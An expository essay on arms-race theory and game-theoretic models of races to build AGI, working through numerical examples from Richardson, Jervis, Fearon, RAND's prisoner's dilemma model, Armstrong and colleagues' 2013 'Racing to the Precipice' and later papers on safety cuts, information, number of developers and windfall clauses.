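The remark that critics of the hypothesis quote most often comes from Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." It is strong evidence against the hope that the Soviets would match American restraint, but weaker evidence that they did not react to American arms. In Richardson's stable example, suppose that the United States is at 100 and the Soviet Union at 50. Each year, reaction adds 20 to Soviet arms, grievance adds 10 and fatigue subtracts 15, so they grow by 15. If the United States cuts its arms to 80, Soviet arms still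 grow, but by 11. Measuring the reaction would require knowing how fast the Soviets would have built without the American cut.

In his Arms Control Wonk article, Michael Krepon defends a looser version of the hypothesis. He argues that Washington and Moscow had different forces and timetables, so they compensated for each other's moves rather than matching them. He sees this most clearly around 1970, when missile defences and missiles with several warheads were maturing, and again about a decade later, when both sides deployed new intermediate-range missiles. An official US history completed in 1981 likewise described "complex patterns of mutual influence". It rejected sweeping claims about action-reaction cycles, inexorable Soviet designs and the momentum of technology. The looser version fits the history better than McNamara's, but offers much less to test statistically.

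Research races need another kind of test, because a state may respond to its rival's progress rather than its rival's budget. Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races*, published in *International Organization* in 1999, compared a model of competition in military research with an actual race. Such a comparison can show that a model is consistent with a case, but a single race cannot rule out other models that would produce the same pattern.

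Rivals can also race without reacting to each other's choices. In the earlier example of two firms seeking a patent, with an added hazard of 2 percent a month, a firm with no rival would be careful, because it would expect to earn 40 that way and about 36 by cutting safety. A firm with a rival does better by cutting safety, whatever the rival does. The rival's presence causes the firm to cut safety, but a change in the rival's behaviour would make no difference, so a Granger test would show the two firms as independent.

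## The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game as models of a race

The prisoner's dilemma shows that an arms race may continue even if both governments think before acting. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report that applies the game to AI. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Both betray, though both would have been better off staying silent, and the two patent-seeking firms that both cut safety end up in the same position.

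In an arms race, the choice between silence and betrayal becomes a choice between restraint and arming. Fearon writes that this became a common model of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Researchers also used a repeated version to represent arms control, since a state may keep an agreement if it expects its rival to respond to cheating by resuming arming.

### The security dilemma

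A state may arm without wanting to attack anyone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for instance, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

Jervis compared the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, a coordination game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the only reason to leave is the fear that someone else will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player also has an offensive motive, because it gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates.

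As a real example of such reasoning, Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building, but Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

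The missing outcome determines which game the empires were playing. If each valued the advantage of building alone more than the money, it was a prisoner's dilemma. If neither did, it was a coordination game, and an agreement not to build might have lasted.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans disagreed about whether the United States was such a state when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country could safely tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters said that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

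George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson showed in "Arms Races and Cooperation" (*World Politics*, 1985) that arms rivalries fit several games. One is chicken, in which each side would rather give way than have both press on. Another is deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint, so they have no reason to negotiate. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Oye discussed how states could make cooperation more likely by changing the payoffs, which might turn one game into another.

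### RAND's model of the AGI race

Abraham and colleagues model two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing what the other has chosen. One of them develops AGI first and receives *A*. The other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting the winner's technology. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

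Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. If both countries hold back, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If only one accelerates, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − *c*, or 7.6 − *c*, while the other expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 − *c*, or 4.4 − *c*. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − *c*.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 6.6 for that country, 3.4 for the other | 5.6 for that country, 2.4 for the other |
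| Both accelerate | 5 each | 4 each |

When *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (6.6 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3.4). When *c* is 2, it is a coordination game, in which a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (6 against 5.6) and by accelerating if its rival accelerates (4 against 2.4).

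The change happens when *c* equals *G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 1.6 here. *G* is the benefit of accelerating before counting the danger. Winning is worth 8 more than losing, and accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points whatever the rival does, from 50 to 70 percent if the rival holds back and from 30 to 50 percent if it accelerates.

The danger, however, does depend on the rival. If the rival accelerates, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so accelerating too adds no further loss. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Accelerating then gains *G* and loses *qc* on average, so holding back is better only if *q* is greater than *G*/*c*. With *c* at 2, *q* must be above 80 percent. A government that is 70 percent sure of its rival's restraint expects 4.92 from holding back and 5.12 from accelerating, so it accelerates, even though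 it would much prefer that both held back. If *c* were 4, it would hold back as long as it was more than 40 percent sure.

This result depends on the assumption that one country's acceleration causes the whole danger and a second country's adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that each country that accelerates adds 2 to the loss that both suffer. A country whose rival accelerates now expects 2.4 from holding back and 2 from joining in, so it holds back whatever the rival does, and the game is no longer a coordination game. In the earlier patent example, by contrast, each firm that cut safety added to the hazard, and the firms could still end up in a coordination game.

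### When the countries choose again and again

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times does not give the players a reason to cooperate. Both will betray in the last round, when nobody can punish them, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The threat of punishment can work only if the players don't know which round will be the last.

In the repeated version of RAND's model, AGI may arrive in any round. If it does not, which happens with probability *p*, the countries collect an interim return from their progress and choose again. Each receives *C* if both hold back and *D* if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone receives *F*. If *p* is 0.9, then on average AGI takes ten rounds and the countries collect nine interim returns.

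If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, small interim returns can make accelerating worthwhile. When *c* is 2, a country that accelerates alone expects 5.6 from AGI itself instead of 6. It makes up this 0.4 loss if accelerating earns it an extra 0.045 in each of the nine rounds.

Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can respond to each other. Under a strategy known as a grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate. Cheating does not pay if

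*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)*G* + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is the loss from the collapse of restraint, which consists of the danger and any reduction in interim returns. The right side is what the cheat gains before its rival responds. If acceleration doesn't affect interim returns, the condition is *c* > (1 − *p*)*G*. With *c* at 1, the countries faced a prisoner's dilemma when they chose only once, but restraint can hold when they choose repeatedly, because (1 − *p*)*G* is only 0.16. The cheat brings on the whole danger, but it benefits from better odds only if AGI arrives in the round when it is accelerating alone.

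Restraint can hold even if the rival does not notice cheating immediately. If the rival takes *k* rounds to respond, the cheat gains (1 − *p*^*k*)*G*, which stays below 1 for *k* up to nine. Interim profits are a greater threat to restraint. Suppose that, compared with mutual restraint, mutual acceleration earns each country an extra 0.1 a round and lone acceleration earns an extra 0.2. The left side of the condition then falls to 0.1 and the right side rises to 0.25, so cheating becomes the better choice.

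### The argument over which game applies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In RAND's terms, *A* is much greater than *B*, so *G* is very large.

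In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because a race would leave less time for safety research and increase the danger of nuclear war. They also lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, since a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

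That is strictly correct, but the revised payoffs hardly favour restraint. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It should therefore race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that cooperation has further benefits, which would break the tie. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint to 4, a state would hold back when it thought its rival more than 50 percent likely to do so. This threshold depends on the exact payoffs, since their order determines only which game the states are in.

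They also argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. This argument applies to the repeated game, because neither state can react to the other when both choose once and simultaneously. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries.

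Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of the case for racing but argue that they show states should not race. If superintelligence would let one state overpower all the others, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. An AI that could defeat any army could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does.

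In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This fits their conclusion that inspectors could miss a lot without ruining an agreement.

In another of their examples, holding back requires much more trust. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers as disastrous as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one.

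The examples differ mainly in how bad it is to hold back alone. In the first, holding back alone is slightly worse than a race, and in the second it is as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman write that states need less confidence in each other as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. That is true in RAND's model if *G* stays the same. But a more powerful AI would probably increase both *G* and *c*, so the argument depends on which grows faster.

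### How costly must a catastrophe be?

The 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues gives thresholds for how large the loss from a catastrophe must be before a moratorium on superintelligence becomes the selfish choice. A safe victory is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe means a loss of *C* for both states (in RAND's model, *C* is instead the interim return). A state can pause to make its AI safe, or race, which improves its chance of winning but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The lower the uncertainty, σ, the more reliably the faster state wins.

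For two equally capable states, let *b* = 0.15/σ. If *C* is above *W*(1 − e^(−*b*))/0.3 − 1, a state will pause when its rival pauses. If *C* is above 0.85*W*(e^*b* − 1)/0.3 − 1, it will pause even when its rival races. The table gives the results for the three combinations of *W* and σ that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| | Pauses if its rival does | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
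| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

Equal states face a prisoner's dilemma below the first threshold and a coordination game between the first and second thresholds. Above the second, each state pauses whatever the other does. In the first row, a moratorium can hold only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The catastrophe has to be almost nine times as bad for the moratorium to hold without the states having to trust each other.

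Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. In an example with the values in the first row, the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is still likely to win while pausing, so it has little reason to risk racing, whereas the laggard has little chance unless it races.

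The 15 percent risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates for human extinction are often nearer 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk, the first threshold in the top row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. In the formulas, one state always wins, even when both pause, so the model compares a reckless race with a slower and safer one. Its "moratorium" does not cover a permanent ban.

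Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game, so seeing two states race would not be enough to tell which game they are in.

### Fearon's objection

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Fearon objected in 2011 that a repeated prisoner's dilemma lets governments make choices, which Richardson's model does not, but weapons do not accumulate from one round to the next and governments can never use them. Other models had some of these features, but he knew of none that combined choice, accumulation over many periods and the option to attack.

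In his own model, two states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as its rival, and the loser disappears. A higher *m* favours defence. If the states value conquest enough and care enough about the future, they both build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. If each has *a* units, this requires *a* + 1 < *ma*, so they stop at the first whole number above 1/(*m* − 1).

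If attackers need a three-to-one advantage, each state stops at one unit, because a second would give it only two to one. Each state stops at two units if attackers need two to one, at three if they need 1.5 to one, and at eleven if they need 1.1 to one. A unit represents what a state can build before its rival notices and responds, so better monitoring also lets states stop sooner.

Arms control has a much smaller role in Fearon's model than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival cheats on an agreement loses one round and can retaliate in the next, but in Fearon's model the rival may conquer it first. An agreement to stay below the stable level of arms would therefore fail, though states with more arms than they needed could sometimes agree to reduce them together.

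When the states are alike, the prospect of an expensive build-up can be dangerous, though the build-up itself is not. In a version where the odds of victory depend on the balance of arms, Fearon gives an example with a stable level of three units each. If an advantage in arms counts for more in battle, the stable level rises to six, and states that start with three units or fewer would rather fight immediately at even odds than pay for the build-up.

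Fearon also considered a state that wants territory facing one that wants only security. War was possible but unlikely, with a probability between 0.2 and 1.5 percent in his five numerical examples. Usually the state that wanted security armed first and the other gave up.

In the later *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), arms also help a state get its way in disputes short of war. Arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to a state because it has to pay for the arms. Other states then feel less secure, so they arm too. In the usual security dilemma, by contrast, states are uncertain whether their rivals want territory. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) extends Fearon's model and finds that an advantage for attackers, which most theorists consider dangerous, can sometimes lead to better outcomes.

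RAND's repeated model of AGI partly answers Fearon's objection, because in it AGI may arrive before a country can punish a cheat. But progress does not accumulate in the model, so a country that has accelerated alone for five rounds loses its whole advantage as soon as its rival accelerates too. If even one round's head start were permanent, the cheat would keep all of *G*, and the grim trigger would work only if *c* were greater than *G*, as in the game played once. With *c* at 1 and *G* at 1.6, the countries would again face a prisoner's dilemma. The model also does not let a country attack a rival's project, an option that Root's 2026 RAND paper adds as sabotage.

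## One-shot models in which developers cut safety to finish first

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt let each side either race or hold back. Other models let a developer choose how much safety to give up for speed, and they can include any number of developers. In the simplest, each developer chooses once and the race then runs to its end, as in early models of patent races.

### Buying a chance of success

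Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analysed a race in which *n* identical firms each spend an amount *x* at the start. The money buys a rate of success, *h*(*x*), which is the probability per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery. If a firm's rivals have a combined rate of *a*, it eventually finishes first with probability *h*/(*h* + *a*). With a discount rate of *r* and a prize worth *W* on the day someone wins it, the firm expects

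*W* × *h*(*x*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*(*x*)) − *x*

and keeps spending until another unit of money would bring in less than one unit. As an invented example, let the prize be 100 and the discount rate 5 percent a year, and let spending of *x* buy a yearly rate of 0.1√*x*.

| Firms | Spending by each firm | Combined rate of success per year | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 0.26 | 46 months |
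| 2 | 12.4 | 0.71 | 17 months |
| 3 | 10.8 | 0.99 | 12 months |
| 5 | 7.8 | 1.40 | 9 months |

A lone firm proceeds slowly because no rival can beat it to the prize. With two or more firms, each additional rival makes the others spend less, since they are less likely to win, but the discovery still comes sooner. Loury showed that this holds generally, given a mild condition on how firms respond to one another. The firms also spend more in total than would maximise their joint profit, because each ignores the loss its spending causes the others.

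Haste in this race wastes money but endangers nobody.

### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers gain speed by cutting safety rather than by spending money. Each of *n* teams competing to build the first AI has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the safety level of the winning team only.

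A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The capability spread, μ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting safety. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, this makes up for only a tenth of the range of capabilities, so the most capable team usually wins. If μ is 0.5, a team that gives up all safety can beat any careful team.

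### Three states of knowledge

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ. On the other hand, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/*n*. Gain and loss are equal when

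*s* = μ/(*en*)

and the teams choose complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formula gives *s* = 1, so there is no risk of disaster.

In the second case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others'. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)^(*n*−1). Weighing gain against loss in the same way gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. In the example, *s* = *x*/2. The better of the two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

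In the third case, every team's capability is public. Let Δ be the capability gap between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger. In the example, the leader's safety equals Δ, capped at 1. It averages 7/12, so the risk is 5/12.

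The table gives the risk of disaster for more teams, with enmity still at 1 and μ at 2.

| | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0 | 33 percent | 60 percent |
| Each team knows its own | 33 percent | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone knows everything | 42 percent | 53 percent | 67 percent |

### Why knowledge is dangerous here

A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because it will probably not win and its carelessness harms nobody unless it does. A strong team would like to be more careful, but it cannot be more than completely safe, so its added caution does not fully offset the weak team's added risk.

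The weak teams' recklessness then leads strong teams to take risks too. When both teams are fully safe, their scores range over 2 points. Once each team's safety is half its capability, scores range over only 1 point, so a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes twice as many possible rivals. A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore accepts a 25 percent risk of disaster, even though it is stronger than three quarters of its potential rivals.

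When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. In the two-team example, the leader is less than 0.2 ahead in 19 percent of races, and its AI is then at least 80 percent likely to cause a disaster. In another 25 percent of races, the leader is more than 1 ahead and can be completely safe and still win.

Public information can be safer than private information. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk for two teams is 42 percent with public information and 56 percent with private, because a second team that hates the leader less gives up more readily when it can see that it is behind. If μ rises to 2, private information is safer again, with a risk of 19 percent compared with 23 percent for public. Total ignorance carries no risk in either case, but this has little practical use because a laboratory will know how good its own models are.

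More teams can also reduce the risk, but only when information is private and μ is large. Weak teams take the risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent. But according to the formulas, adding teams starts to lower the risk only at a μ of about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is already down to 5 percent. So in this example adding teams helps only when the race is already fairly safe.

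### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised it by adding luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a state that leads by *d* points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.25 wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 2, 82 percent if it is 6 and 99 percent if it is 20.

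Risk is usually higher in more decisive races, because a given cut in safety improves a state's chances by more. Decisiveness also affects whether states should know each other's capabilities. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private if *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When capabilities are public, the danger comes mainly from evenly matched states, which have much less reason to cut corners if luck plays a larger part. Under secrecy it comes from weak states, whose behaviour depends less on luck. However, secrecy does not help much in this example if the race is extremely decisive, because the 2013 formulas then give a risk of about 49.5 percent either way.

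Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States had turned to secrecy and speed. This fits the model, but the country had also entered the war by then, which would probably have had the same effect. Their example of a state that wrongly thinks it is behind is the United States after Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles in 1957. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. But the United States reacted by building more missiles, while the model is about cutting safety.

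Another of their changes assumes that both sides carry out dangerous tests, so the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. If each side contributes half of the overall safety, the risk in the two-team example with no information rises from 0 to 50 percent, because a team that cuts corners still gets the full improvement in its chances of winning, but its cut reduces overall safety by only half as much.

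A laboratory can reveal how capable it is without publishing how it got there. In Gan's model, each laboratory devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research. If all of them published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added, so they would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Real open releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain when firms can adjust their speed during the race.

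### The number of rivals

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion about the number of players. Each of *N* players chooses how reckless to be, and a catastrophe happens if the most reckless player passes an unknown threshold. If there is no catastrophe, more reckless players have stronger technology and are more likely to win. A player's chance of winning is then *x*^α divided by the sum of *x*^α over all players, where *x* is a player's recklessness and α is similar to the decisiveness parameter in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

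If the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to recklessness, then in the safest equilibrium it is

1/(1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*)/((*N* − 1)απ))

where π is the value of winning compared with the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose that winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, so π is 0.1, and that α is 30. Two players then run a 42 percent risk, five run 32 percent and ten run 21 percent. With α at 3 the figures are much lower, but they still fall as players join, from 6.7 percent with two players to 2.6 percent with ten. A single developer would be safer than any of these groups.

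This contradicts the 2013 model because the two models treat careless losers differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness matters only if it wins. As the field grows, each team is less likely to win, so it expects less harm from cutting safety, while doing so still improves its chances of winning by the same amount (at least when nobody knows any capabilities). In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers everyone even if it loses. As others join, the harm it expects from being the most reckless hardly changes, but a small advantage is less likely to be enough to beat all of them.

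Polborn's figures also assume that the players settle on the best equilibrium. In another equilibrium, every player is as reckless as possible, because a player who becomes careful alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. This is like a stag hunt in which all the hunters expect the others to leave for rabbits.

### Racing for something not worth having

A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper in which more firms do increase the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

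They also find a critical number of firms, above which all of them race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI. As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, doom costs every firm 50, and the risk of doom is 20 percent. With four equal firms, each expects 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 50 = 10. With ten, each expects 8 − 10 = −2. The critical number is eight, and it would be lower if each new firm also raised the risk, as in their model.

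If one of the ten firms dropped out, the other nine would carry on, so it would face the same danger with no chance of the prize and would expect −10 instead of −2. It therefore races, though it would prefer that nobody did. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda says that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that AI companies may support regulation out of self-interest, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

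Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous if it is above. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect, so it spends some of the extra resources on safety. In a crowded field, the approach of AGI leaves the average firm worse off, and only winning makes up for that. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers favour limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough support to pursue safety as well as speed.

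Other policies might work by influencing rivals. If one firm could convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors would slow down too, and all of them could be better off. A cautious public laboratory might have the same effect. In Gan's model, however, a laboratory that adopts the jointly best pace on its own achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because rivals slow only part of the way. With a different prize structure, their response might not help at all.

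Gan also shows that the effect of adding laboratories depends on whether each one adds its own hazard. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same, each laboratory races harder as others join. If each laboratory brings its own fixed hazard, laboratories may put less of their computing power into capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, because moving first has an advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

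### Cheaper computing power

Firms in these models start with their capabilities or resources, but in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) they buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. More computing power improves both, with exponents β for performance and α for safety (unrelated to Polborn's α). Higher performance also makes an AI harder to make safe, to a degree θ. If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ).

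Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of a safe outcome are 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance. If θ is 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending raises the odds to 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they fall to 7.6 to 1. For identical firms, expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is also when increasing both kinds of spending in proportion lowers the odds. θ could even be negative in some markets, for instance if customers refuse to buy an unsafe self-driving car.

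Subsidising one developer has less predictable effects. A very large subsidy can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety, like a leader in the 2013 model that is far enough ahead to be completely safe. A small subsidy can increase the risk, especially if it helps a laggard catch up. Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy often increased the risk even when it went to a developer somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals, but usually reduced it when that developer was much more concerned.

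### Sharing the prize

A government or the firms themselves could also make winning matter less. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a promise to the 2013 model. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and firms consider the donation a fraction *w* as bad as a disaster, then enmity in effect shrinks to (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*) of its original value.

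Suppose that in the two-team example with public information, the winner gives away half the prize and *w* is 0.2. Each team then values donated money, whoever donates it, at 80 percent of money it keeps. A safe win is worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and a loss to a safe winner is worth 0.4 instead of 0. Enmity in effect falls from 1 to 0.56, and the risk of disaster falls from 42 percent to 25 percent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.49, so both have a reason to sign an agreement to donate before the race.

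This depends on the losers caring about the causes that receive the money. If they considered the donation as bad as a disaster, *w* would be 1 and the clause would change nothing. The winner must also keep its promise. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities, but they repeat O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that a firm that has already won might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

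### Conclusions that survive and conclusions that reverse

| Conclusion | Models in which it holds | Models in which it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rises with the value of winning compared with losing | Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Polborn, Bova and colleagues | None of these |
| Risk rises when a small cut in safety buys a larger advantage | Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn, and usually Emery-Xu and colleagues | None in general |
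| Risk rises with the number of developers | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan, and usually Armstrong and colleagues | Polborn; Armstrong and colleagues if capabilities are private and μ is large |
| Risk rises when rivals know each other's capabilities | Armstrong and colleagues if enmity is high; Emery-Xu and colleagues if the race is decisive | Armstrong and colleagues if enmity and μ are low; Emery-Xu and colleagues if luck matters more |
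| Risk rises with developers' resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues if there are many firms; Jensen and colleagues if θ is high | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues if there are few firms; Jensen and colleagues if θ is low |

The agreement on the first two conclusions is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these models extend the 2013 one and all of them assume that a developer can improve its chances of winning by being less safe. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that a bigger prize or a better return on recklessness makes developers more reckless. The disagreements depend on questions that researchers could in principle investigate, such as whether a laboratory that is losing the race can still cause a disaster.

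Developers in all these models also commit once and for all. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, the models therefore leave out observation and coordination over time. A laboratory cannot slow down for a month to see whether its rivals follow, then speed up again if they don't.

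## Models in which rivals can speed up or slow down over time

When rivals can watch each other's progress, one that falls behind may speed up or give up. Extending the earlier patent race from one research step to two shows why. The patent is worth 150, and each firm pays 1 a month for a 2 percent chance of completing its current step, with the same discount rate as before. If both firms have one step left, each has an expected discounted profit of (0.02 × 150 − 1)/(0.005 + 0.04), or about 44.

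If one firm has completed its first step and the other has not, the laggard needs a success just to draw level, which would be worth 44. A 2 percent chance of that is worth 0.89 a month, less than the research costs, so the laggard gives up. With no rival left, the leader has an expected payoff of 80. The firms therefore compete only over the first step, even though the patent comes after the second. If the patent were worth 200, drawing level would be worth 67 and the laggard would stay in the race.

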